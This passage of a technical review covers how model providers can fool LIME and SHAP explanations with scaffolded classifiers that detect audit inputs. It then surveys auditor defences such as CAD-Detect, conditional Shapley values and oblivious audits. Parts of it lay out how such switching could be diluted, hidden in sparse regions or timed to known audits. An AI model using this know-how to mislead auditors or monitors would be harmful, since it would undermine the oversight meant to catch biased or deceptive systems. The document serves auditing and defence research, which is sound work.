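Dᵢ is the distance between the applicant and bᵢ on the features being replaced, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A large house is now mostly paired with prices near its own. The model still receives the strange mixtures, and the detector may still detect them, but they have little weight. An auditor can try many neighbourhood sizes without sending the model more inputs, because only the weights depend on σ.

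Detectors became significantly worse at separating real records from mixtures as σ shrank. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues then repeated the COMPAS attack on ten randomly chosen people, too few to give a success rate. The innocuous column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, which gave race a larger share of the total attribution than Kernel SHAP did.

Neighbourhood SHAP also measures something narrower than SHAP, because it compares the applicant with similar people instead of with everyone. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, one day's high temperature raised the prediction according to SHAP but lowered it according to Neighbourhood SHAP with a small σ. Both results fit the data, since rentals generally rise with temperature but fall slightly at very high temperatures. As σ approaches zero, so does every attribution, because the method is comparing the applicant with near copies. Distances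 also become less informative when there are many columns, which is a problem for data like Communities and Crime.

Logical rules can exclude impossible inputs directly. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues introduced CLIME, a version of LIME that draws its copies almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy a formula the user writes. For a bank's customer data, one such rule is that students are unmarried and under 35.

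To counter scaffolding, Shrotri and colleagues developed CLIME, which they used to limit how many features could differ between a copy and each of the three real records nearest to the person. On COMPAS, race was the top feature in 60% of 200 explanations with a limit of two, but the innocuous feature came first almost every time with a limit of five or more. The ranking for an honest model hardly changed with the limit, so a ranking that flips as the copies move away from real records is a warning sign. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, whose defence filters out suspicious answers, notes that CLIME needs discrete data and rules written by someone who knows the field. The detector in this test had learned to recognise LIME's copies, so the 60% figure may fall if a provider prepares for CLIME.

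Vu, Mai and Thai (2025), in *EMaP*, take a geometric approach. They assume that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are columns. EMaP estimates a flat approximation to that surface around the applicant and several other real records, then adds noise only at right angles to it:

copy = record + noise − (the part of the noise that lies along the surface)

EMaP pushes its copies off the surface on which real data lie, at right angles to it. Vu and colleagues justify this by considering the shape of the whole cloud of points. They prove that, when the noise is small enough, noise at right angles to the surface distorts the distances between points no more in the worst case than noise along it does. They then trained detectors with full knowledge of EMaP's settings. On two image datasets and on German Credit and Communities and Crime, these detectors were markedly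 worse at recognising EMaP's copies than at recognising LIME's or SHAP's.

Preserving distances does not guarantee that a detector will fail, however. In Anders and colleagues' example, taxes are always 0.4 times income. Noise at right angles to that line breaks the equality, so a detector that checks for exact equality would catch every copy, however small the noise. Any noise also gives a yes-or-no column a value that no record contains. Vu and colleagues measured only how well the detectors worked, not whether the protected feature returned to the top of the explanations. They acknowledge that estimating the surface can be very hard for complex data.

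### Averaging over real people

Taken literally, Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP needs no artificial inputs. The value of a coalition S is the model's average output over real people who share the applicant's values on S:

v(S) = E[ m(X) | X agrees with x on S ]

Shapley values calculated this way are called conditional, or on-manifold. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that two models with the same outputs on all real data must get the same conditional attributions. A scaffolded classifier with 100% fidelity would therefore get the same attributions as the biased rule it conceals.

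The result weakens gradually as fidelity falls. Suppose a scaffolded classifier and its biased rule give yes-or-no answers, coded 1 and 0, and disagree for a share ε of real people. For any coalition S, their values of v(S) then differ by at most ε on average across people. An attribution is an average of differences between two such values, so the attributions for the classifier and the rule differ by at most 2ε on average. Slack and colleagues' classifier for fooling SHAP on COMPAS had a fidelity of 91%, so ε is 0.09 and the limit is 0.18. If race split defendants evenly and were unrelated to the other features, race's attribution under the biased rule would be 0.5 in size, so the scaffolding could not hide it from most explanations.

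Frye and colleagues tested the idea on census data with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the ordinary SHAP value for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional SHAP values for sex were similar for the two networks.

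Realistic inputs also help explain models that aren't built to hide bias. In another test, Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 features and trained a model to find outliers, which differed from the other records in their first five features. A correct explanation should have ranked those five highest. Ordinary Shapley values failed to do so in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and two-thirds with the most noise, while conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

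The averages are hard to estimate. If nobody else in the data has the applicant's exact income, the only matching record is the applicant's own. When every feature value is unique in this way, v(S) equals m(x) for every coalition S except the empty one. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between m(x) and the average prediction, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model.

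Frye and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first trains a generator to fill in the missing features and runs the audited model on the completed records. These records are still artificial, so a detector can pick them out by the generator's mistakes. The second trains a separate model to predict the audited model's output from a real record with some features hidden. This method runs the audited model only on complete, real records, so there are no artificial inputs for a detector to find.

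Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that, when the second method uses a finite dataset, the best possible second model reproduces the averages over exact matches, including the useless ones for unique applicants. Strong limits on the second model's flexibility may prevent this, but the estimates then depend on those limits. Yeh and colleagues also object that the method ignores how the audited model behaves away from the data, although this is its main advantage for an auditor facing a scaffolded classifier.

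They argue that even exact conditional values can be manipulated where data are sparse. The 2ε limit allows this because it is an average over everyone. If one applicant in a thousand has a certain combination of values, a provider could give innocuous answers to nearly all applicants with that combination and lose less than 0.1% in fidelity. The few who still got the biased answer would then have misleading explanations. Yeh and colleagues propose another version, Joint Baseline Shapley, which accounts for how likely each mixture is among real data, so a model's outputs on improbable mixtures have little influence.

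### Credit for features that the model does not use

Conditional attributions also give credit to features that the model ignores. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, that are always equal in real data, with each value equally common. The model returns A and never looks at B. For an applicant with a 1 in both, the values are:

| Features kept | Conditional average | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
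| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Everyone with B = 1 also has A = 1, so the conditional average is 1. Independent replacement sets A to 0 half the time regardless of B. With conditional averages, each feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both get 0.25. With independent replacement, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0, which correctly describes how the model works.

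If A is race and B is living in a certain district, a lender that uses only the district gets the same conditional attributions as a lender that uses only race. The problem is smaller when the match is imperfect. If the district matches race for 95% of people of each race, the lender that uses only the district gets attributions of 0.275 for district and 0.225 for race for an applicant whose race and district are both coded 1. The ranking is now correct, but an auditor could still mistake the large attribution for race as evidence that the lender uses it. AXE has a similar weakness.

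As a model becomes more accurate, its conditional attributions reflect the model less and the data more. Frye and colleagues show that a perfect model's conditional attributions measure how well each feature predicts the actual outcome. They checked this with a model that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional attributions for the original model. Race could therefore receive a large conditional attribution in an accurate credit model just because it is correlated with default in the data.

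Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for an explanation to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues treat two models that behave identically on real data as equally biased, whatever their formulas contain. Yeh and colleagues consider an explanation less faithful to the model if it credits an unused feature. For an auditor, the answer depends on whether the rule they are enforcing concerns the outcomes for each group or the use of the protected feature. If race and district were always equal in real data, an auditor could find out which one the lender used only by testing an input in which they differed. A detector could recognise that input because no real applicant would look like it.

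## Detecting that a model switches behaviour

Realistic sampling makes perturbed inputs harder for the detector to recognise. An auditor can also keep the ordinary perturbed inputs of LIME or SHAP and compare the model's answers to them with its answers to similar real records. If the model switches rules on perturbed inputs, some of those answers should be inconsistent.

Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* turns this idea into a test. The auditor sees only final decisions, without probabilities, and doesn't know the type of model, but has an independently collected sample of real records. The test checks for conditional anomalies, which are decisions that are unusual for their inputs. An unusual input alone doesn't count as an anomaly, which matters because nearly all of LIME's inputs are unusual.

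### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

The test rests on a scoring method called KNN-CAD (k-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detector), which has five steps:

1. Run the real records through the model and store each record with its answer.
2. For the input under examination, find the k stored records closest to it.
3. Divide these neighbours into those with the same answer as the input and those with the other answer.
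4. Reduce each group to a single distance from the input. Call it b for the neighbours with the same answer and a for those with the other answer.
5. Compute the score, a / (a + b).

Suppose the model refuses a perturbed copy of a loan application. The refused neighbours are at distance 1 and the approved ones at distance 3, so the score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the model had approved the same copy, the score would be 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Changing the answer always turns a score of s into 1 − s. The score is 1 if all the neighbours have the same answer as the input, and 0 if none do.

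Carmichael and Scheirer used the 15 nearest neighbours and measured the distance to the farthest one that shares the copy's answer and the farthest one that doesn't. The score therefore depends on these two distances, not on how many neighbours are in each group. Suppose 14 of the 15 neighbours share the copy's answer, the farthest of them at distance 3, and the other neighbour is at distance 2. The copy's score is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, but it would have been 0.6 if the model had given the copy the same answer as that one neighbour. The scores are therefore most trustworthy where all the neighbours have the same answer. In tests on Communities and Crime, other ways of summarising the distances separated honest from deceptive models about equally well.

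### Comparing real and perturbed inputs

A single low score is weak evidence that a model switches behaviour, because real applicants near the boundary between approval and refusal also get low scores. The detection procedure, CAD-Detect, therefore compares two groups of scores. The auditor stores nine-tenths of the real records as the reference set and keeps the rest for testing. The explainer makes perturbed copies of the test records, and KNN-CAD scores the test records and their copies.

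For each group, CAD-Detect draws the cumulative curve, which gives the share of inputs at or below each score, and measures the area under it. The detection score is

Δ = area for perturbed inputs − area for real inputs

and the auditor flags the model if Δ reaches a chosen threshold. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the area under a cumulative curve equals 1 minus the average score. So Δ is just the average score of the real records minus the average score of the perturbed copies. A Δ of 0.30 means that the model's answers to perturbed inputs fit their neighbours 0.30 worse, on average, than its answers to real people do.

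This makes it possible to work out how much a switch adds. Let r be the share of perturbed copies on which switching rules changes the answer, and let s be the average score those copies would have had under the biased rule. Each change turns a score into 1 minus itself, so if the answers to real records stay the same, the switch raises Δ by

r · (2s − 1)

If the switch changes half the answers and s is 0.8, Δ rises by 0.30. If s is 0.5, the neighbours carry no information about the right answer, and the switch adds nothing to Δ no matter how many answers it changes.

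### What the experiments found

Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt Slack and colleagues' scaffolded classifiers on COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, using the same kind of biased one-feature rules. Against LIME, the provider's detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on real and on perturbed inputs) of 99%, and fidelity was 99% or 100%. Against SHAP, balanced accuracy was 71% to 85%, and fidelity was 91% to 93% on COMPAS, 83% on German Credit, and 97% to 99% on Communities and Crime.

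The last figure is far above the 75% that Slack and colleagues reported for the same dataset, where fidelity had been lowest. The apparent trade-off between hiding bias from SHAP and applying it to real cases therefore varies a good deal between implementations. The new figures also indicate how often the biased rule still processes SHAP's inputs. On COMPAS with one made-up column, if the two rules agree half the time, a fidelity of 93% implies that the detector recognised about 86% of real defendants. A balanced accuracy of 82% then means that it caught about 78% of SHAP's mixtures, while the other 22% or so went to the biased rule.

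The table gives the detection scores. The "honest" models appear to apply the biased rules openly, so "honest" means only that they don't switch behaviour. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for one innocuous feature and the second is for two.

| Dataset | LIME, honest | LIME, scaffolded | SHAP, honest | SHAP, scaffolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
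| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Every scaffolded model scored higher than every honest one tested with the same explainer. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates them. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12.

SHAP's mixtures combine values from real records, so they tend to have informative neighbours, and an honest model's predictions for them are about as consistent as its predictions for real people. LIME's noisy copies lie farther from any real record. An honest model's predictions for these copies already look inconsistent, so the scaffolding adds less inconsistency. The distance that makes LIME's copies easy to recognise therefore also makes the innocuous predictions harder to identify as anomalous.

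This is clearest on Communities and Crime, where the scaffolding raised LIME's detection score by only 0.03, compared with 0.19 on COMPAS. The made-up columns are unrelated to race, so the two rules should disagree on about half the copies in both datasets. With r = 0.5, the formula gives s = 0.69 for COMPAS and s = 0.53, barely better than chance, for Communities and Crime. That dataset has about a hundred noisy columns, so the nearest real towns are so far away that their answers predict almost nothing.

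### Choosing the threshold beforehand

Carmichael and Scheirer list a threshold range of 0.11 to 0.12 among their experimental settings, but this range also happens to separate the models they tested. An auditor has to choose the threshold without knowing which models are honest.

For LIME the range is about as wide as the random variation in the scores. Over ten runs, the honest COMPAS model scored 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the scaffolded models for Communities and Crime scored 0.12 with the same standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.115 would flag the honest COMPAS model in about three runs out of ten, and would miss each of these scaffolded models about as often. (The published figures are rounded, so this is only a rough estimate.)

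The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the randomness that Carmichael and Scheirer describe comes from the perturbations, the made-up columns and the provider's detector, but not from the auditor's choice of real records. If their test sets were the same size as Slack and colleagues', the average score for real applicants in German Credit would be based on only ten people, a tenth of the test set.

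There were also only three honest models for each explainer. With no false alarms in three trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is itself optimistic, because the threshold was fitted to these same models.

Consistency checks with fixed thresholds can also raise more false alarms when the data change. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports this for a different task, detecting attacks on a model that processes text. Four checks had a false alarm rate of 5% on the tuning data, but between 8% and 18% on new data with the same thresholds.

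Differences in the false-alarm rate matter when deceptive providers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 audited models are scaffolded and the check detects all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49 honest models, so 29% of the flagged models are deceptive. At 18%, it flags 176 honest models, and only 10% of the flagged models are deceptive. A flag would then be a reason to examine the model more closely, but not enough to accuse its provider of deception.

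Setting a separate threshold for each dataset would help a lot. On COMPAS alone, any LIME threshold between about 0.12 and 0.29 would have worked. The auditor doesn't have an honest version of the model to compare it with, but could train substitutes. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) do this in *Deceptive AI Explanations* for another kind of deception, in which a provider alters a text classifier's explanations after computing them. They train 35 imitations on the classifier's decisions and check whether the provider's explanations are outliers compared with the imitations' explanations.

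An auditor using CAD-Detect could likewise train imitations on the audited model's outputs for real records and compute Δ for each. The imitations would copy the model's behaviour on real people but contain no switch, so their scores would show how much inconsistency to expect on that dataset without one. A model without a switch might still behave more erratically on strange inputs than its imitations do, so the comparison would not settle every case. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test this procedure.

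### Discarding suspicious inputs

The third procedure, CAD-Defend, tries to repair the explanation. It scores each perturbed copy with KNN-CAD, discards any that score below a cut-off and generates replacements until the explainer has as many copies as it normally uses. In the experiments the cut-off was 0.75, so a copy was kept only if the neighbours with the other answer were at least three times as far away as those with the same answer.

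It isn't obvious why this should work, because a copy that the innocuous rule answered will survive if its answer happens to match the neighbours' answers. Suppose the biased rule returns race, the innocuous rule returns a made-up column, and a copy's real neighbours always share its race. The neighbours' answers then equal the copy's race, so every surviving copy's output does too. For nearly all the survivors, the output also equals the made-up column, because the innocuous rule produced it. The exceptions are copies that the detector misclassified as real records, which survive even when race and the made-up column differ. Because of these copies, race matches the output more often than the made-up column does.

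The neighbours will sometimes be misleading, and the auditor then keeps a copy whose output matches the made-up column but not race. Roughly, race ranks first if the neighbours are misleading less often than the provider's detector misclassifies copies as real inputs. CAD-Defend should therefore perform poorly where neighbours are least informative.

The defence returned race or gender to first place in most explanations, except on Communities and Crime with LIME and one innocuous feature. There, Carmichael and Scheirer found that the defence moved the white share of the population to second place more often, but not to first. CAD-Detect still flagged that model, with a score of 0.12.

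Each explanation also received a score for how well it ranked the features that the biased rule used above those it didn't. CAD-Defend improved this score for all ten combinations of explainer and scaffolded classifier. For LIME on COMPAS with two made-up columns, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.31, matching the honest model's.

Another of their measures is weaker evidence than the rankings that the defence works. The mean squared difference between the defended attributions and those for the undisguised model was at most 0.05, which they describe as near zero. But in Slack and colleagues' COMPAS example, the deception succeeded completely and shifted two LIME coefficients, race's and the made-up column's, by 0.42 each. In a table with ten features, that is a mean squared difference of only 0.035.

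Filtering also affects honest models. For LIME on Communities and Crime, it lowered the honest model's ranking score from 0.21 to 0.16. An auditor who applies CAD-Defend to every model as a precaution will make some accurate explanations worse, so it makes sense to report the filtered and unfiltered explanations together and to investigate any large difference between them.

### Honest models that look inconsistent

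CAD-Detect assumes that a model without a switch treats perturbed inputs much like their real neighbours. In the experiments, the models without a switch were an easy test of this assumption because each applied a single rule to a single feature. Even so, their LIME scores were between 0.07 and 0.11. A model without a switch that combines dozens of features could score much higher.

A correct answer can also be inconsistent with the model's answers for similar records. Suppose a model openly uses race, and SHAP replaces only the race in a defendant's record. The model's answer changes, as it should. But the nearest real records resemble the defendant in all the other columns, and many of them may have the defendant's original race and answer. KNN-CAD would then give the new answer a low score, because its distance counts every column, regardless of how much each one matters to the model.

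A model may switch behaviour for a legitimate reason. For example, a lender might automatically refuse any application whose entries contradict each other, such as one from a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. This rule guards against fraud and typing errors, but it also gives many perturbed inputs a different answer from their neighbours. Carmichael and Scheirer mention two other motives, protecting privacy and preventing rivals from using the model's answers to copy it. CAD-Detect can provide evidence that a model treats perturbed inputs differently, but the auditor has to find out why by other means.

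### Deception that leaves few traces

The formula for the effect of a switch also implies that the check can miss a switch between two rules that rarely disagree. The two rules in the experiments disagreed about half the time, but two realistic credit models would disagree less often. If the disagreement rate r fell from 50% to 10%, the scaffolding would raise LIME's detection score on COMPAS by about 0.04 instead of 0.19.

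The average also dilutes deception that affects only some people. If a provider scaffolded the decisions for a tenth of COMPAS defendants, LIME's detection score would rise only from 0.11 to about 0.13. The explanations for the other defendants would reveal the bias, unless the provider discriminated only against that tenth. An auditor can guard against dilution by computing Δ separately for different groups of applicants, but making more comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm.

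Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that they did not test irregular deception, and cite Schneider and colleagues as evidence that it is hard to detect. This evidence is indirect, because that study varied how strongly the provider altered the explanations, not how often. When the alterations were very small, a detector trained on labelled examples rarely exceeded 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Above a certain strength, accuracy exceeded 90%.

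They also prove that no detector can catch every lie from decisions and explanations alone. If a system consistently calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match, someone who knows nothing about cats and dogs cannot detect the swap. They conclude that detection requires some knowledge of the subject or the model, and recommend that laws give auditors access to the model itself.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about services that explain their own decisions to customers. A service that hides its real reasons must give inconsistent answers for some inputs, but a customer needs many queries to find them. In an example with German Credit and a neural network, the chance of finding one was low. An auditor facing a scaffolded classifier is better placed than a customer, because LIME and SHAP automatically send thousands of the kind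 of query that makes the model switch.

### Records and queries

KNN-CAD's reliability depends on its reference set. Carmichael and Scheirer note that realistic records can be expensive or difficult to collect. Records supplied by the provider are a poor substitute because the provider could choose which ones to supply. Records from another region or decade may also fail because the provider's detector might classify them as perturbed. The model would then apply the innocuous rule to both the reference records and the explainer's copies, so its behaviour would look consistent.

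However, the auditor doesn't need many records. On COMPAS, KNN-CAD performed almost as well with a tenth of the data. CAD-Detect's score became stable at about 1,000 perturbed copies. Explaining 617 defendants with LIME's default of 5,000 copies each takes about 3.1 million. Detecting a switch can therefore take far fewer queries than computing the explanations, which matters when a provider charges for queries or limits them. The auditor also has to send these queries in a way that doesn't reveal the audit.

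### Later tests

Independent tests of CAD-Detect are scarce. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) applied it to scaffolded neural networks on the three usual datasets and a fourth on payment fraud. The networks scored between 0.19 and 0.22, and a threshold of about 0.11 flagged all four. The score on Communities and Crime was 0.19, compared with 0.12 in the original experiments, which is another sign that scores depend on how researchers build the models and the test.

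Four networks that relied on a planted pattern without switching behaviour to hide it scored between 0.003 and 0.026. The gap is much wider than the one Carmichael and Scheirer found with LIME, which suggests that false alarms may be less common for some models. But Kumar and Kasyap give no scores for the ordinary networks they trained on clean data, the kind an auditor would meet most often.

Kumar and Kasyap also tested networks trained to conceal their reliance on a feature without switching behaviour. CAD-Detect flagged none of them, as expected of a test for switching. A low CAD-Detect score is therefore some evidence against scaffolding, but it doesn't rule out other ways of hiding bias.

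## Auditing with real inputs and hidden queries

A scaffolded classifier still applies its biased rule to real records, so an auditor can expose the bias by running real records through it and comparing the results across groups. This doesn't require an explanation method or perturbed inputs.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

The usual measure is the disparate impact ratio, or demographic parity ratio, which is the rate of favourable decisions in the worse-off group divided by the rate in the better-off group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Regulators often require at least 0.8, according to *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025).

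Slack and colleagues report a ratio of 0, the worst possible value, for their biased rules. The detector's mistakes on real cases raise the ratio. If these mistakes fall evenly on both groups, the classifiers that fooled SHAP have a ratio of about 0.10 on COMPAS and 0.33 on Communities and Crime. Even 50 real cases from each group would show either disparity clearly.

Subtler bias takes more data to detect. With 200 people in each group and approval rates near one half, chance typically shifts the difference between the rates by about 5 percentage points. An auditor would need more than 4,000 cases to establish a gap of 3 points.

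A company can also manipulate an audit by choosing which cases are examined. Lafargue and colleagues show how a company asked to supply a sample of its own data could pick one that looks fair but stays close to the full dataset. As a safeguard, they propose that a supervisory authority with access to the full data draw many random samples of the same size and measure how far each is from the full dataset. If the company's sample is farther from it than 95% of the random ones, the authority should suspect manipulation.

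This works better against large deceptions than small ones. Suppose a company approves 30% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.6. To show a ratio of 0.8, its sample must have a 40% approval rate for the first group. A random sample of 200 people from that group would rarely be off by more than 6 points, so the authority would notice a 10-point difference. If the true rate were 38%, the sample would need to be off by only 2 points, which could easily happen by chance. An auditor who draws the cases independently avoids this problem.

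### What causes the gap

A gap in outcomes doesn't show whether the model uses the protected feature or other features correlated with it. The law doesn't always require an auditor to know which. Lafargue and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a hiring process because of its disparate impact, whether or not the employer had based decisions on race. But the 2026 rule change removed the effects test from Regulation B, so an auditor checking a lender against that regulation needs evidence about what caused the gap.

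The lender that decides by race alone has approval rates that differ by 100 points between the races. For the lender that decides by district alone, the gap is 90 points, because district matches race for 95% of applicants of each race. Both lenders fail the outcome test badly. An auditor can still tell them apart using real records, because about 50 of every 1,000 applicants live in a district that doesn't match their race, and the two lenders make opposite decisions on all of them.

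That comparison is easy because it involves only two columns. With dozens, the auditor has to find people who differ in race but are alike in everything that may properly affect the decision. Close matches will be scarce, and the company may dispute which columns should have to match.

### Changing only the protected feature

An auditor who can't find a real match can make one by changing only the protected feature of a real record, then check whether the decision changes. The altered record is still a perturbed input, but it differs from the real one in only one column, whereas LIME's copies differ in all of them.

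A detector trained on LIME's noise would probably miss a record in which only race has been changed, because the record contains no noise. A detector trained on SHAP's mixtures has few such records in its training data. Slack and colleagues made those mixtures by replacing a random subset of each record's features. If every subset is equally likely and the table has ten columns, about one mixture in 1,000 changes only race.

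Even a detector that catches these records doesn't protect the provider completely, because the original record still gets the biased rule's answer. If the biased rule uses race alone and the detector recognises all the original records as real, then

share of decisions that change = (1 − c) + c · r

where c is the share of altered records that the detector catches and r is the share of people for whom the biased and innocuous rules disagree. When the detector misses a record, the biased rule answers it and the decision always changes. When the detector catches one, the decision changes only if the two rules disagree about that person. If they disagree about half the people, then half the decisions change even with a perfect detector. A model that ignores race would never change its answer.

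With a perfect detector, however, altering any other column would change as many answers as altering race. The auditor should therefore also alter a column that ought not to matter and compare the results. If the answers change equally often, the model is probably switching rules on unusual inputs, the inconsistency that CAD-Detect tests for. If they change more often when race is altered, race affects the decision on records that the detector classifies as real.

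No one seems to have published a test of single-feature changes against a scaffolded classifier, so these predictions rest on the classifier's definition. The method should work worst where the protected feature is strongly correlated with other columns, as the white share of the population is in Communities and Crime. A provider who expected this test could also prepare for it.

Changing the race column does not change the model's decision if the model infers race from a name or an address. The lender that decides by district would pass this test for the same reason, despite its 90-point gap in outcomes.

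### When the provider knows the auditor's questions

The tests so far rely on the model giving the same answer to the same input, no matter who sends it. A provider who can identify the auditor's queries in other ways, such as by an announced audit date or a special account, can give innocuous answers for real records too.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported a related case at Meta in an article dated 31 December 2025, which is among the winning work on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. The regulators were checking Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs.

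According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their aim, according to the documents, was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, the staff went four days without finding any scam ads. Japan did not impose the verification rule.

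Meta's spokesperson replied that this wasn't misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. The deletions did remove real scams, but once staff had cleaned up the results of the regulators' favourite searches, those results were no longer a fair sample of all the ads. Meta didn't have to show regulators different results from anyone else, because it knew which searches they would run.

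Meta then extended the method to other countries. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article, quotes a document about keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta's handling of scam ads breached the Digital Services Act.

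### Checking answers against correct labels

An auditor who already knows the right answers can check whether a provider has altered its own. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses a provider that receives all the audit queries at once, knows that they are audit queries, and changes as few answers as possible to make the two groups' rates equal. The auditor has a correct label for each query and rejects the answers as dishonest if too many are wrong.

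The labels have to be secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows the auditor's standard can choose answers that look both fair and honest whenever such answers exist. A public dataset like COMPAS is therefore a poor basis for this check.

Its power also depends on how accurate the model is. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, hiding a 10-point gap means changing 20 answers. If the model is right 95% of the time and the changes fall at random, 19 right answers become wrong and one wrong answer becomes right. The number of errors rises from 20 to 38, which an auditor should notice. If the model is right only 80% of the time, 16 right answers become wrong and 4 wrong ones become right, so the errors rise from 80 to 92. A slightly less accurate model that hides nothing might also make 92 errors.

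In experiments, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used census records to predict whether a person had a job, with race as the protected feature, and photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling, with gender as the protected feature. To simulate dishonest providers, they applied four standard methods for making models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. The providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the model's entire gap.

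They then set the auditor's limit at the error rate of the best model they could train for each task, and increased the audit from 100 queries to 5,000. The gap that a provider could hide fell to zero only for smiling, which is easy to predict. For the other photographic attribute and both census models, a provider could still hide part of the gap however many queries the auditor sent.

Their theory also implies that the check cannot catch the provider when the correct labels show no gap between the groups, which is when discrimination is hardest to justify. The check fails in this case because evening out the answers brings them closer to the labels.

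Correct labels are also hard to find in lending and bail. For example, nobody knows whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

### Hiding which answers count

An alternative is to stop the provider from knowing which answers matter. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, first work out how easy cheating is when the provider does know. Let d be the gap between the groups' rates, ε the largest gap that the auditor accepts, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of people from each group in the audit. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by 1/n₀ or 1/n₁, so the provider has to change at least

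m = (d − ε) · min(n₀, n₁)

answers, rounded up. With 400 queries split evenly and a gap 0.01 over the limit, that is 0.01 × 200 = 2.

To catch such changes, the auditor mixes in check items, which are queries whose usual answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from asking the model earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes the answer to any of them, the auditor has caught the manipulation. With n queries, m changed answers and k check items, each of which has a probability q of going unrecognised,

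P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q · m/n)ᵏ

If the provider changes two of 400 answers, an auditor using 20 check items that the provider can't recognise has a probability of 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%, of catching at least one change. To reach 95%, the auditor would need to know about 310 of the 400 answers in advance, which would make the audit almost unnecessary.

Godinot and colleagues' protocol works as follows:

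1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor picks a random part of the pool and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor computes the gap from the retrieved answers.

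In private information retrieval, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the wanted position and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table of answers by this list without decrypting it, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the wanted answer. The provider never learns which answer the auditor retrieved, and the auditor learns nothing about the others, which protects the provider's trade secrets. The provider doesn't have to change its model. For a table big enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took about a millisecond.

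The provider now has to make the whole pool look fair. If the 400 audited cases come from a balanced pool of 2,000, removing an excess of 0.01 from the pool takes 10 changes instead of 2. But 10 in 2,000 is the same share as 2 in 400, so each check item is no more likely than before to reveal the manipulation.

Detection improves because the provider can no longer be sure of passing. A random sample of 400 cases may show a larger gap than the full pool, so a cautious provider has to reduce the pool's gap well below the limit. The table assumes a limit of 0.10, approval rates near one half and 20 unrecognised check items. The last row uses a normal approximation for sampling variation.

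| Situation | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider knows the 400 cases | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Cases hidden, provider passes half the time | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Cases hidden, provider passes 95% of the time | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 58% |

Hiding the cases therefore makes the provider choose between a serious risk of failing and a serious risk of exposure. But with only 400 cases, an excess of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling error, so a provider that changed nothing would still pass about 41% of such audits.

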